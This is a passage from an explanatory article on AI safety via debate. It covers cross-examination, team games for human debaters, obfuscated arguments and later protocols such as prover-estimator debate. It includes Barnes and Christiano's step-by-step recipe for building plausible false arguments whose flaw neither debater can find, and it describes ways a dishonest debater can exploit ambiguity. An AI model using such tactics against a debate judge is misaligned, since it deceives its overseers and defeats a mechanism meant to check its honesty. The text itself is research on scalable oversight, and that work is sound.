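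2. **The copy usually answers that it means the ice and the air.** The honest debater attacks the claim that the iceberg sinks lower, because the air doesn't sink, but escapes. In the numerical example, the combined displacement stays at 900 millilitres.
3. **The copy refuses to answer, or rejects both options.** The honest debater rewords the question to meet any reasonable complaint, and then quotes a reply to show that the opponent is being evasive.

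Barnes and colleagues thought the honest debater should win reliably in the first two cases, but only expressed a hope about the third. A refusal may look to the judge like a careful objection to a badly worded question, which was also a problem in free-text debates. But if the copy won't say under cross-examination whether a claim is true, the dishonest debater can't easily rely on that claim later, because the honest debater can quote the refusal. Barnes and colleagues still thought some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might defeat the rule.

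A debater can also use cross-examination before any dispute arises, to make the opponent take a position or to find claims that both sides accept. This provides much of the precommitment that Barnes wanted, without anyone having to write out the whole argument.

### A computation too large to describe

Barnes and colleagues use a long computation to show why ambiguity limits plain debate even in theory. In their example, a simple computer runs for 2ⁿ steps, and its state at any step (the full contents of its memory) is too large for the judge to read in full. The dishonest debater makes a false claim about the computer's final state.

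If the states were small, the dishonest debater could state what the memory contains halfway through the computation, and the honest debater could find the error by repeated halving, as in the debate about counting primes. For a computation of 2⁴⁰ (about 1.1 trillion) steps, 40 rounds are enough to reach a single step that the judge can check.

When the states are too large to write down, the debaters can only describe them in part. The first round still works. Only one halfway state follows from the true starting state. If each state also has only one possible predecessor, only one halfway state leads to the false ending. These two halfway states differ in at least one bit, so the honest debater asks what that bit is. If the answer matches the state that follows from the start, the error is in the second half, and otherwise it is in the first. (Barnes and colleagues print these two the wrong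 way round.)

In later rounds, the start, middle and end of the disputed stretch may all be ambiguous. A huge number of possible middle states fit some reading of the start, and a huge number fit some reading of the end, but none fits both. The honest debater can't find the faulty half with any practical number of questions. The dishonest debater can defend whichever half is attacked by choosing a reading that makes it look correct, as the debater in the iceberg example did.

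Plain debate can't solve problems beyond PSPACE, however cleverly the debaters play. A computer can work out who wins any such game by trying every line of play while storing only the current one. That line is no longer than the transcript the judge reads, so polynomial memory is enough.

With cross-examination, the honest debater can question a copy of the opponent frozen at the start of the game. It might ask for the value of bit 12 at step 500 billion. The copy's most common answers to all such questions make up a complete table of the computation, although nobody writes it out. The table may be vast, but a short question can point to any entry because a step number below 1.1 trillion has at most 13 digits.

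The honest debater looks for a step where this table breaks the computer's rules and steers the debate to it. Each step involves only a few bits, so the judge can check it. If the dishonest debater repeats the table's bits, the judge sees an invalid step. If the dishonest debater changes one of them, the honest debater questions the frozen copy about that bit until its answer contradicts the new claim.

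### From PSPACE to NEXP

NEXP (nondeterministic exponential time) is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in exponential time. It is like NP with "exponential" in place of "polynomial", so a solution may be exponentially long. NEXP contains PSPACE, and most computer scientists believe it is larger.

Colouring a map with three colours so that no neighbouring countries match becomes a NEXP problem when the map is enormous and described only by a short program that tells whether any two countries share a border. Suppose Alice claims that a map of 2⁴⁰ countries has such a colouring. She can't show the judge all of it, so Bob asks her frozen copies for the colours of two neighbouring countries. If Alice has a valid colouring, her copies can answer from it and Bob will find nothing wrong. If no valid colouring exists, any consistent set of answers must give some pair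 of neighbours the same colour. If Bob knows where that pair is, he asks about it, and the judge only has to run the short program and compare two colours.

The result resembles an earlier one about interactive proofs, in which a powerful but untrustworthy prover tries to convince a fast verifier. Around 1990, computer scientists proved that one prover can convince a verifier of the right answer to any problem in PSPACE, and that several provers who can't communicate with each other can do so for any problem in NEXP. Questioning the provers separately helps because the verifier can check their answers against each other, as police do when they interview suspects in different rooms.

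In multi-prover interactive proofs, the provers cooperate to convince the verifier, who uses random questions to catch false claims. This works only if the proof is rewritten in an algebraic form that spreads any error widely. Debate doesn't need this rewriting, because an opponent who wants to win will point out the error. But it relies on the much stronger assumption that the opponent plays perfectly.

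Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, note that the main theorems about interactive proofs fail when a computation depends on answers from a "black box". Human judgement is a black box in this sense, because a verifier can ask for a verdict but can't rewrite the reasoning behind it as equations. Competition between the provers makes efficient checking possible again.

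Brown-Cohen and colleagues also point out that isolated copies of a language model are easy to make by removing the debate's earlier messages from the model's input. Theorists were still working with cross-examination in 2026, in *Debate is efficient with your time* and *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*.

*Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, a July 2020 comparison of methods for supervising AI, lists debate with cross-examination separately from plain debate. It presents its results as lower bounds, so a method might be able to solve problems outside the complexity class it is listed under.

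The argument for NEXP also requires the honest debater to know how the dishonest one's copy will answer. Barnes and colleagues justify this by making both debaters copies of one model. A reader objected that two copies needn't know the same things. If two copies of a person raced to solve different puzzles, each would concentrate on their own and learn little about the other's. The person who replied said the debaters could share activations, the intermediate results that a neural network computes, as well as the network itself, so that one model would do most of the thinking for both sides. They were fairly uncertain about this detail, but less uncertain than they were about whether anything of this kind would work.

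A debater who knows every answer the copy would give still has to find the one that is wrong. Like the PSPACE result, the theorem assumes unlimited computing power, and this assumption later caused serious problems in the physics debates.

### Substitutes for copying a person

Nobody can freeze a human debater, so Barnes and colleagues designed two games meant to give people similar incentives.

One way to implement cross-examination relies on backtracking in good faith. If a debater asks about an earlier statement and gets an unexpected answer, the debate returns to the round in which the opponent made that statement. The opponent confirms what they meant, and the debate continues from there, with the questioner free to choose a different line of attack. When a debate reaches the end without backtracking, both debaters have correctly predicted every answer they wanted to use, which has the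 same effect as committing the opponent to those answers from the start.

A debater who expects to lose could keep sending the debate back to an earlier point so that it never finishes. The two people therefore have to cooperate on the procedure while competing over the answer, and tell each other enough to avoid constant surprises. Barnes and colleagues thought this acceptable because the cooperation only makes up for the fact that human debaters can't be copied. The game can finish quickly if both debaters act in good faith, but otherwise the number of replays could grow exponentially.

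The other game uses teams of two. Alice and Bob debate while their partners wait outside. The debaters also write notes, hidden from the judge, about what their statements mean. If Alice asks in round five about something Bob wrote in round two and suspects that he has changed its meaning, she can challenge his answer. Bob's partner then reads the debate and notes only up to round two and answers the same question. Alice's partner reads the whole debate and both unlabeled answers, then guesses which one came from Bob's partner. If the guess is right, Alice's team wins.

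If Bob has changed his meaning to suit the later debate, his partner's answer will probably look different from his own, and Alice's partner should be able to tell the two apart more than half the time. If Bob has been consistent and written clear notes, the two answers should be indistinguishable.

Barnes and colleagues had not tested the team game by February 2020. They had tried cross-examination in some practical cases, presumably with backtracking, but they don't describe how they ran those debates.

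### Blind guesses and leaked information

Readers quickly found problems with the team game. One asked what would happen after a wrong guess. Even if a wrong guess lost the debate, a blind guess would be right half the time, so a dishonest team should challenge whenever its chance of persuading the judge falls below 50%. A dishonest team that would win only 10% of debates before the judge could win 50% by challenging. Under such a rule, honest debaters could never reach the 90% target, however good the judge was.

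The reader also noticed that a challenge leaks information. Alice's partner would read the whole debate and know which of two conflicting answers Alice needs them to give later. A dishonest debater in trouble could make a challenge just to inform their partner. Allowing only one challenge per debate wouldn't help much, because a dishonest team could use it early to deny the honest team a challenge.

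Another reader called blind guessing a fatal flaw and thought an unjustified challenge should have almost no chance of winning. In this reader's version, Alice asks a yes-or-no question about an earlier round. Bob and his partner answer separately, with the partner relying on Bob's notes from that time, and Alice wins if they disagree. This version needs neither the guess nor a partner for Alice, but she could ask something so obscure and irrelevant that two honest people might well answer differently.

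The first reader replied that Alice's partner had a useful job. A person can see that "dog" and "canine" are usually the same answer, and can recognise when the difference matters. Yes-or-no questions don't require that judgement, but they catch fewer tricks. Suppose Bob claims to be thinking of a word but keeps changing it to fit the clues he has given. Asking him and his partner whether there is a word won't expose him, because both can say yes, but asking them to name it will, unless he wrote it down.

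Bob's team could even agree to answer yes to every question. The first reader suggested asking one of them the opposite question at random. The other reader pointed out that Alice also uses the answers in her argument, so she can word a question to make a yes help her. But that reader agreed that something about the arrangement was odd.

One reader also objected that Bob's partner might predict how the debate would go and give the answer Bob was going to need. The reader preferred to have Alice question Bob directly as soon as she suspected that he was exploiting an ambiguity. If his answer ruled out her line of argument, she would have to start another. The reader thought this would be safer but take longer.

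In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano described a simpler team game. When a debater asks about an earlier statement, a teammate of the person who made it answers after reading the debate only up to that statement. Nobody has to guess who wrote what, which removes both blind guessing and the leak to the questioner's partner. Debaters also have a reason to write clear notes, since a confused teammate can lose them the debate. But an honest debater with poor notes may now look dishonest. Under the updated backtracking rules, debaters are asked to discuss in advance how they will answer questions. A surprised questioner can return to the point where the opponent first used the disputed term and change their own answers and what they chose to dispute.

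### How well it worked with people

Barnes and colleagues reported that cross-examination seemed to help and looked promising in several practical examples. In 2021, Barnes told Filan that it was the rule she was most pleased with, and she listed ambiguity among the problems the team thought they had fixed. None of these accounts compares debates with and without cross-examination, or gives the number of debates that used it. The team was also changing other rules, so an improvement in the debates wouldn't show which change had caused it.

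Backtracking weakens the practical evidence further because it requires the dishonest debater to help establish what each statement meant. An honest win therefore shows that lying is harder when the liar has to keep to one meaning, but it provides little evidence about a liar who tries to exploit the questioning itself, for example by confusing the copy or dragging out the debate. Barnes and colleagues listed this as an open concern, because debate would be useless for training if a dishonest debater could regularly force a draw.

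The iceberg example is better evidence than the general reports of success because readers can check that each consistent answer leaves the opponent a false step to attack. It shows that cross-examination can defeat a known ambiguity when a single question separates the readings. Barnes and colleagues offered only a "hand-wavy argument" that it would also work for ambiguities that need many questions.

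### A game that may have no equilibrium

Cross-examination gives a dishonest debater two conflicting aims. Its copies have to give matching answers, or the opponent will quote the contradiction. But if the opponent can predict those answers, it can work out where to attack. Since the opponent is another copy of the same model, the debater has to coordinate with some copies of itself while staying unpredictable to another. Barnes and colleagues suspected that a game with these incentives has no equilibrium, meaning that one side could always do better by changing its strategy.

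They illustrate this with a game of rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, in which all four players are copies of each other. Teammates have to make the same move or their team loses, but they can't secretly agree on one.

In the ordinary game, each player can choose randomly among the three moves, and neither can gain by doing anything else. In the team game, two teammates who choose randomly and separately match only a third of the time. To be sure of matching, they must settle on one move, such as rock. But the other team consists of copies who can work this out and will settle on paper. The first team should then switch to scissors, then the other to rock, and so on without end. Random play would solve the problem if teammates could share a secret coin toss, but the rules don't allow it.

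The map example has the same difficulty when no valid colouring exists. Alice's copies have to agree on one false colouring, and Bob can beat any given colouring if he knows where it fails. If Bob usually checks one border, Alice does better with a colouring that fails elsewhere, until Bob learns to look there. In the NEXP argument, Bob knows Alice's plan, so he doesn't have to keep adapting. In training, whether he wins could depend on how quickly he adapts to each new false colouring. Debates between people can't show how serious this problem would be, because it arises when programs adapt to copies of themselves over many games.

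## False arguments whose error neither debater can find

The theory behind debate assumes that an honest debater knows where the opponent's argument goes wrong, and recursion and cross-examination help a debater who does. In February 2020, Barnes and colleagues warned that a real debater may be sure an argument is false but unable to find the false step. By December, the revised rules still did not solve this problem.

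### An argument from the Bernoulli principle

The warning drew on a physics debate in which Barnes argued both sides. The question was which of two pipes squirts water farther. Barnes believed that, without friction or other energy losses, both pipes must squirt equally far, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine.

The dishonest side argued from the Bernoulli principle: if the height stays the same and no energy is lost, a liquid's pressure is lower where it flows faster. This suggested that one of the two pipes had higher pressure and should therefore squirt water farther.

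Barnes was fairly sure this was wrong. A real difference between the pipes would have to come from energy losses, and the Bernoulli principle assumes there are none. But as the honest debater she couldn't say which step was false.

Barnes and colleagues don't identify the mistake, but it may be the assumption that higher pressure makes a longer squirt. Under the Bernoulli principle, pressure and energy of motion add up to a constant, so the slower water has more pressure but less energy of motion to begin with. If both pipes open to the air at the same height, the two streams should leave at the same speed.

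The honest debater could have answered with the perpetual motion argument, which is simpler and perhaps more convincing. The team didn't want to depend on that, because the judge would have had to weigh two large arguments instead of one small claim. They thought narrowing the dispute was more likely to work in subjects the judge doesn't understand.

Under the February rules, the judge assumed an argument was correct if the opponent couldn't show a flaw in it. A dishonest debater could therefore make up a very large, slightly flawed argument and claim that it supported their side.

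### Choosing halves at random

In the debate about counting primes, the honest debater has to know at every step which half of the range has the wrong count. Barnes and colleagues describe a similar debate in which the debaters can count exactly only in short ranges. For longer ranges they have an estimate that is right on average but seldom exact, though they know the exact total for one very long range.

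Suppose the range consists of 1,024 short ranges, and the dishonest debater claims a total that is 8 too high. This debater estimates the count in each half, then adjusts both estimates equally so that they add up to the false total. The claimed count for each half is now 4 too high on average. The honest debater knows that at least one half must be wrong, but can't detect an error of 4 with such rough estimates, and so has to pick a half at random.

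The expected error halves with every split. After ten splits, the debate reaches one of 1,024 ranges, each short enough for both sides to count. If the estimates added no errors of their own, at most 8 of these ranges have a wrong count, so the honest debater has less than a 1% chance of ending up at one. In general, a debate will probably miss every error if it has many more rounds than it would take to halve the total error down to one.

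### The December 2020 finding

Barnes and Christiano reported in December that a dishonest debater can often create this situation deliberately, in ordinary language. They called the result an obfuscated argument. It has these features:

- Both debaters know that the conclusion is false.
- A small number of false steps make the whole argument invalid.
- The argument is so large that a debater who explores it without knowing where to look will probably miss them.
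- Neither debater knows where they are, so the honest one can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) describe the problem as one in which the dishonest debater's strategy takes little computation, but the honest debater has to solve an intractable problem to beat it.

A judge can't reject every large argument, because honest debaters need large arguments too. Suppose an honest debater defends a true conclusion with a long, correct chain of reasoning in which any error would be fatal. The dishonest debater can say that there must be an error somewhere but that they can't find it. To the judge, this looks the same as a debate over an obfuscated argument, since in both cases one debater calls a complicated argument reliable and the other calls it too risky to trust. Checking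 one step hardly helps the judge tell the two apart, because almost every step in an obfuscated argument is also correct.

Irving and colleagues noticed a similar difficulty in 2018. They wanted judges to reward debaters who admit that they don't know something and can justify their ignorance, but debate becomes useless if a debater can successfully plead ignorance on every question. A debater who says "There is a flaw, but I can't find it" is pleading ignorance. Judges who accept this plea can't let any long argument win, while judges who reject it leave debaters able to win with obfuscated arguments.

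The honest debater can escape this problem if the judge accepts that any flaw in the argument would have been easy to find, because the opponent's failure to point one out then counts in the argument's favour. Barnes and Christiano therefore add the condition that the honest debater can't convince the judge of this. The honest debater may fail to do so because the claim isn't true, because they don't know whether it is, or because they know it only from having seen many similar arguments, which is hard to demonstrate in a debate.

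Researchers already knew that perfect play might take an impossible amount of computation. The 2018 paper also described a related problem with simulations that involve chance. A dishonest debater could choose the random events so that each step looks plausible but the final result is extremely unlikely. For example, if a thousand coin tosses all land heads, no single toss looks wrong. The only new observation Barnes and Christiano claimed was that people can often build such cases in natural-language debates and that these cases look much like honest play. If so, the problem could affect debates on almost any subject.

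*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) treats obfuscated arguments as the main way debate could fail to give the answer a full examination would have given. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), an opponent facing one can do no better than guess at random.

### A number that is hard to factor

RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number made by multiplying two secret primes. A computer can quickly show that such a number isn't prime without finding the two factors. Barnes and Christiano imagine a debate about whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors smaller than itself.

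The honest debater says it does and cites a test that identifies numbers that aren't prime. To show that the test is reliable, they claim that a lemma (a preliminary result) is true and implies that the test always works.

The dishonest debater says the number has no such factors. If it had any, the smallest would be no larger than the number's square root. The dishonest debater picks a number X in that range and claims that there is no prime factor up to X and none between X and the square root. One of these claims is false, but the debater has chosen X so that, as far as anyone knows, it could equally well be either. (Barnes and Christiano don't restrict the search to numbers below the square root. Without that restriction, the honest debater could always name a false claim in the first round, because one of the two primes is below the square root and the other is above it.)

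If the honest debater could always tell which claim was false, they could factor RSA-2048. Each correct answer would halve the range containing the smaller prime factor, so about a thousand correct answers would identify it. If the debater guesses instead, the chance that the prime is still in the range after 100 rounds is about 1 in 10³⁰.

The dishonest debater can reply to the honest proof in the same way, by saying that one of the steps must be wrong but it doesn't know which. In both debates, splitting the argument further leads to a claim that one side calls correct and the other calls very probably correct. The judge could tell the two arguments apart by checking every step, but developers with enough computing power for that would hardly need a debate. They could have both debaters write out their full proofs and have a model trained to imitate a human checker read them.

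Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would defeat debate in practice. The proof that the test works is fairly short, and the honest debater could probably persuade the judge that finding an error in it would be much easier than factoring the number. Judges could also learn to distrust arguments that divide an enormous search into ranges. But Barnes and Christiano thought other obfuscated arguments would be harder to recognise, noting that people have believed incorrect proofs for years.

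*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) restates the example with many ranges at once. Alice divides all the candidate factors into ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. At most two of these claims are wrong, and Bob has to check every range to find them.

The same post gives an example of how this lengthens a debate. Suppose an AI system solves a problem in 1,000 steps that people can't follow, and each step takes another 1,000 to explain in terms a person can judge. A full explanation would take a million steps. If Bob can point to the one step he thinks is wrong, Alice only has to explain that step, and the debate takes about 2,000 steps. If neither of them knows which step is wrong, Bob needs all million, so the debate is no shorter than the full explanation.

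### One false claim among 1,024

In an appendix, Barnes and Christiano use formal logic to build a false argument of any size with exactly one error at the bottom. The construction depends on the logical rule that "if A, then F" is false only when A is true and F is false. In every other case the statement counts as true, even if A and F are unrelated.

Suppose the dishonest debater wants to prove a false claim F. They pick a claim A that, as far as either debater knows, has a 50% chance of being true, and make two claims.

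- **Claim 1:** A is true.
- **Claim 2:** If A, then F.

If claims 1 and 2 were both true, F would follow. F is false, so exactly one of the claims is false. Claim 1 is false if A is false, and claim 2 is false if A is true. The honest debater knows this but has to guess which claim to dispute.

If the honest debater disputes claim 1, the dishonest debater picks another uncertain claim, B, and supports A like this:

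- **Claim 1.1:** If B, then A.
- **Claim 1.2:** If claim 1.1 is true, then A.

If the honest debater disputes claim 2, the dishonest debater uses an uncertain claim C in the same way:

- **Claim 2.1:** If C, then claim 2 is true.
- **Claim 2.2:** If claim 2.1 is true, then claim 2 is true.

The table shows which of these four claims is false in each case. Each row has a 25% chance.

| A | B | C | The only false claim |
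|---|---|---|---|
| False | True | True or false | 1.1 |
| False | False | True or false | 1.2 |
| True | True or false | True | 2.1 |
| True | True or false | False | 2.2 |

Splitting a true claim in this way always gives two true claims, and splitting a false one always gives one true and one false. Each level doubles the number of claims at the bottom, but only one of them is false. After ten levels there are 1,024 claims, so an honest debater who guesses at each level has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching the false one. Otherwise, the debate ends on a true claim, and a judge who correctly finds it true sides with the dishonest debater.

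The dishonest debater doesn't have to write all those claims, because the debate follows a single path. Ten pairs are enough, and the debater can make up each one when it is needed. Cross-examination helps little because none of the claims is ambiguous. The dishonest debater, who doesn't know which claim is false either, can answer every question consistently without revealing it.

### Making the claims sound relevant

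A purely logical version would look strange in a physics debate. If A were "the number of primes below 10⁴⁰ is even", claim 2 might say that if this number is even, the water level falls when the iceberg melts. No sensible judge would accept that as physics. Barnes and Christiano therefore give a recipe for arguments that sound natural:

1. Start with an answer to defend, which may or may not be true.
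2. Choose a related claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong.
3. Make sure the claim has enough substance that, if it is false, assuming it would help support the answer.
4. Make sure it sounds like something an honest debater would say.
5. Argue that the claim is true and that it implies the answer, and do the same again for whichever part the opponent disputes.

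"If B, then A" is the logical counterpart of the claim in step 2. It is always true when A is true, and true half the time when A is false.

After enough rounds, the debater either ends up defending something true, which is easy, or has collected a set of relevant false claims that they are allowed to assume because the opponent disputed something else each time. With enough false assumptions, they can easily defend a false conclusion.

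### The physics arguments

Barnes and Christiano wrote that, as far as they could tell, a debater could construct such an argument for every physics question they had been studying. They published examples for the iceberg problem and two others, one about a circular train track and one about a ball on a string.

Each example is a tree of questions, with an honest and a dishonest answer to each. The dishonest answers to the lower questions are supposed to imply the dishonest answer to the question above. In one tree, the dishonest debater supports the answer "It speeds up" by answering yes to two smaller questions. The argument is flawed if the lower answers don't imply the one above, or if a dishonest answer is obviously worse than the honest one. Barnes and Christiano saw no easy way to find the flaw except to look at every question. At all the early branches, it was unclear which half of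 the tree contained the mistake.

For comparison, Barnes and Christiano also drew parts of two honest arguments as trees. One had around 30 questions with less than half of the tree filled in. At the bottom, the debaters' largest disagreement was over a claim that one gave a probability of about 100% and the other gave 96%. To side with the honest debater on such claims, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

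The judge needs so much confidence because of the logarithmic score. If the honest debater gives the claim a 99.9% probability and the dishonest one gives it 96%, the honest answer gets the better expected score only if the judge is about 98.9% sure that the claim is true. A judge who is 98% sure, which is very confident for someone new to the subject, would favour the dishonest debater.

The dishonest debater can also make a reasonable-sounding case against a true conclusion without finding an error in any step, because small doubts about each step add up. If an argument has 60 independent steps and the judge is 99% sure of each, the judge should be only about 55% sure that they are all correct.

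The other honest tree was for the problem of the three icebergs in baths. It had more than 20 questions, but only one branch had reached the bottom. Barnes and Christiano thought the honest debater would probably lose if the judge had to rule on one of its questions, because they hadn't thought hard enough about which Wikipedia quotations could support the answer. The honest debater would have to rebuild that part of the argument around all the forces on the iceberg, including gravity and the buoyancy of both water and air.

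Barnes and Christiano looked for features that would distinguish obfuscated arguments from honest ones. Obfuscated arguments don't reflect the debater's actual reasons for believing the answer, but many honest arguments don't either. An expert may have reached the answer by intuition or a shortcut and has to build a longer argument for the judge. Obfuscated arguments also have many steps that all have to be right, but so did the honest argument trees.

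The tactic also appeared in free-text debates, including a format in which one debater explained an argument and the other questioned it. It was harder to tell how much the tactic helped dishonest debaters in these formats, because they had so many other ways to win.

The trees show that someone who knows the physics can write these arguments, but not how often a judge would accept them. Barnes told Filan that the team hadn't "robustly experimentally shown" that the strategy works. The team had come up with a number of the arguments and concluded from examining them that a debater could get good at producing them with practice. She was pessimistic herself, but didn't think this should necessarily convince other people. She said she might notice that an argument looked odd in a debate about mechanics, because arguments about energy are usually simpler than arguments about forces. She wouldn't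 know what a reasonable argument looked like in quantum physics, and most judges are in the same position with mechanics.

### What limited debaters can establish

The theorems about PSPACE and NEXP assume that debaters have unlimited computing power, which nobody expected of real ones. The hope was that real debaters would have clever internal representations of a problem and could unpack just the parts a judge needed to see. Barnes and Christiano came to think that a judge can essentially trust only conclusions that someone with the debaters' own computing resources could verify. If the debaters run in polynomial time, these are the conclusions in the complexity class MA.

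The complexity class MA stands for Merlin–Arthur. Merlin, who has unlimited computing power but may lie, writes a proof of polynomial length, and Arthur checks it in polynomial time using random numbers. With high probability, Arthur must accept some proof of every true claim and reject any proof of a false one. MA contains NP, and many theorists suspect the two are the same. So in theory, a debate between limited debaters may achieve little more than one debater could by writing a complete proof for a machine to check.

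Random checks can still help with some large arguments. Suppose an argument has 1,024 steps and its conclusion is wrong only if at least a tenth of the steps are wrong. If a tenth are wrong, 44 random checks have about a 99% chance of finding a bad step. But if one wrong step can ruin the argument and only one is wrong, 44 checks have about a 4% chance of finding it. Barnes and Christiano conclude that judges can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search or robust enough to survive a few errors. Debates might still verify arguments too large for an unaided person to check, but those arguments may have to be small compared with the computation used in training.

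They believed that many important decisions can't be justified in this way. Experts are often right to be 90% confident in an answer even when they can't write a step-by-step argument that justifies that confidence to a layperson. Their concepts keep their reasoning short, and they may trust those concepts because of experience. Explaining the answer without the concepts takes far longer, and an expert who follows the long version may be no better than anyone else at spotting a mistake in it. A machine that has learned useful shortcuts from data could have the same difficulty.

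In an example Barnes gave Filan, one debater says that energy is the best way to approach a physics problem, and the other prefers forces. Neither has a proof, only experience with many past problems. In principle, the debater who favors energy could claim that the method worked well on each half of those problems and invite the opponent to challenge either claim. But a system that learns efficiently doesn't retain how a method did on every example, so neither debater would know which half to dispute.

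For this kind of knowledge, Barnes and Christiano were considering another method, which Barnes called imitative generalisation. A program searches for written guidance that helps people label known examples correctly and that they find plausible in advance. Suppose all the huskies in a set of training photos are standing in snow. A neural network may learn to recognise the snow. People who know nothing about dog breeds would still find "a husky is a grey, wolf-like dog" more plausible than "any picture with snow shows a husky". Barnes said nobody had a practical version yet.

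Barnes and Christiano thought this problem might also limit iterated amplification, a related method in which a model learns to answer hard questions by breaking them into easier ones. A bad breakdown includes smaller questions that the model can't answer, and it can be impossible to tell from a good one without going through the whole tree of questions.

### Objections from readers

One reader of the December post proposed that both debaters write out a detailed argument before the debate, in language the judge can understand, and then quote short passages from each other's text. The honest debater would either find a contradiction or point to an unsupported claim, which the opponent would have to defend by quoting the sentences that supported it. One of the post's authors agreed that this works and said it was close to how they imagined running debate in practice. But it only covers arguments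 short enough to write out in full, which limits it to problems in the complexity class MA.

Another reader suggested that the honest debater start a debate about whether the opponent's argument is obfuscated. The author called this the obvious next step but worried that the honest debater might be unable to show the judge why the argument is suspicious. For example, someone who has solved many physics problems may feel that one approach will get messy and another will stay clean, but a judge without that experience can't check that feeling.

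A reader of *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* doubted that such arguments are possible on every subject. The liar has to spread the chance of an error over many separate claims. This is easy when the question is where a prime factor lies, but may often be hard elsewhere, because a false account of a subject whose facts are closely connected soon contradicts itself. If researchers could tell in advance where obfuscation is possible, judges could trust debates about everything else. The reply was that weaker forms of obfuscation are probably common. A debater asked for the best example of something can give the best one found so far while knowing that more work would turn up a better one. Unlike in the factoring example, though, an opponent with more time can beat that answer.

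In the physics tree for the ball on a string, a reader noticed that the honest debater had spread doubt evenly over every part, as someone would who knew only that the conclusion was false. The reader asked whether the team had shown the arguments to other experts to see if they could find the flaw. The author said the team hadn't done so systematically and would be excited to see others try. The author added that a negative result would be hard to interpret, because machines might be able to use the strategy even if people aren't naturally good at it.

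## Later protocols for arguments whose error cannot be found

Barnes and Christiano found no debate rule that could deal with obfuscated arguments, so they turned to imitative generalisation, also called "learning the prior". It is meant for knowledge learned from patterns in data, which debate checks poorly, and it works by searching for good written guidance, such as the description of a husky. In *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, Barnes describes the search as finding the guidance z that maximises log P(z) + Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z). The first term measures how plausible people find the guidance in advance. The second adds up how likely they think each known label yᵢ is for its example xᵢ, assuming the guidance is right. Models that imitate people's ratings do most of the scoring, and people then apply the best guidance to new cases. But guidance that covers everything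 a model knows could be impossibly long, and some of that knowledge may be impossible to put into words. Barnes hoped that debate could help people use a very long text, and she and Filan discussed combining the two methods. She called imitative generalisation more a research proposal than an algorithm, and the later *Notes on Learning the Prior* also describes the idea as far from worked out.

### Writing out the whole argument

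In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced doubly-efficient debate, which is restricted to arguments that a debater can write out in full. Alice writes down every step of her reasoning in a form that a person could check. Bob names one step that he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step.

If the reasoning has T steps, the honest debater needs on the order of T log T computation, only a little more than carrying out the steps takes, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with T. Obfuscation fails because the argument is written out in full and Bob can check every step. But both debaters must predict very accurately what a person would say about any step.

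Some steps are matters of opinion, so Alice gives a probability for them. In one example, she reviews research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves out a study because she thinks there is a 75% chance that a person would call it clearly flawed. If Bob objects, human raters judge the study. Alice wins if the share who call it clearly flawed is close enough to 75%.

This version works only if small errors in such judgements don't add up to a large error in the final answer. With the constants in the published protocol, it also needs millions of ratings if a one-point error in the judgements can shift the final probability by up to one point. A practical version might need far fewer, because researchers seldom try to keep the constants small in proofs like this.

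The protocol can't handle an argument that is too long for Alice to write. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* notes that an explanation that doesn't use a language model's learned shortcuts could be as long as all the text the model learned from. If Alice expanded only the disputed step, Bob would again need to know which step to dispute.

The same post discusses letting Bob test whether Alice can answer the questions she relies on. In the factoring example, Bob multiplies two large primes and asks a fresh copy of Alice about the factors of the product. He knows the factors, so he can catch her if she falsely claims to know them. But Bob can't always make up a problem together with its solution. Some puzzles based on cryptographic hash functions, for example, are as hard to construct with a known solution as they are to solve. A reader pointed out that the copy could answer "I don't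 know". The reply was that this would count against Alice only if Bob's problem was about as hard as the original, and the researchers didn't know how to establish that.

### A prover and an estimator

In prover-estimator debate, a protocol from 2025, Bob no longer has to find the error. Alice, the prover, makes the argument, and Bob, the estimator, says how likely each part is to be true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare Bob to a code reviewer, who may struggle to find a bug but can often tell where bugs are likely and ask for tests of those parts.

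The debate runs as follows.

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob states the probability that the answer is yes. Alice gets a small reward, which is larger on average the more likely Bob thinks her answer is.
2. Alice says whether Bob's latest probability is too high, too low or about right.
3. She splits the claim into smaller claims whose answers would settle it.
4. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false answers to these smaller claims.
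5. A program compares these probabilities with his earlier one. If they don't match, Alice gains points if she named the direction of the error correctly and loses points if she got it wrong.
6. Alice picks one of the smaller claims, and the debate returns to step 2.
7. In the last round, a human judge checks the claim, and the judge's verdict takes the place of Bob's new probabilities.

The game is zero-sum, and the stakes rise every round. Alice has to point to a flaw in Bob's estimates, whereas OpenAI's rules required Bob to point to a flaw in Alice's argument. As a result, Bob wins if neither of them can find the bad step in Alice's argument.

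### Why Bob doesn't have to find the error

Suppose Alice defends a false claim by splitting it into ten parts that must all be true. Exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which. To keep the example short, assume the judge checks whichever part Alice picks.

Bob says that the main claim has no chance of being true. He then says that exactly one of its ten parts is false, and that each is equally likely to be the false one. Each part therefore has a 90% chance of being true, but all ten cannot be true together, which matches his first estimate. If he had treated the parts as independent, he would have implied a 35% chance that all ten were true, and Alice could have gained points from the mismatch.

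Alice picks a part and says 90% is too low. She gains 0.1 if the part is true and loses 0.9 if it is false, so her average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. She does no better by saying 90% is too high. The table shows what happens if Bob gives each part a different probability.

| Bob's probability for each part | Alice's average gain if she says "too low" | Alice's average gain if she says "too high" |
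|---|---|---|
| 80% | +0.10 | −0.10 |
| 90% | 0 | 0 |
| 99% | −0.09 | +0.09 |

Bob can safely give each part a 90% probability because 90% of the parts are true. He also gave Alice's opening answer a probability of zero, so she gets no reward for it, though she would have received the full reward for the true answer. Under the earlier rules, Bob would have had to dispute one part and would have lost nine debates out of ten.

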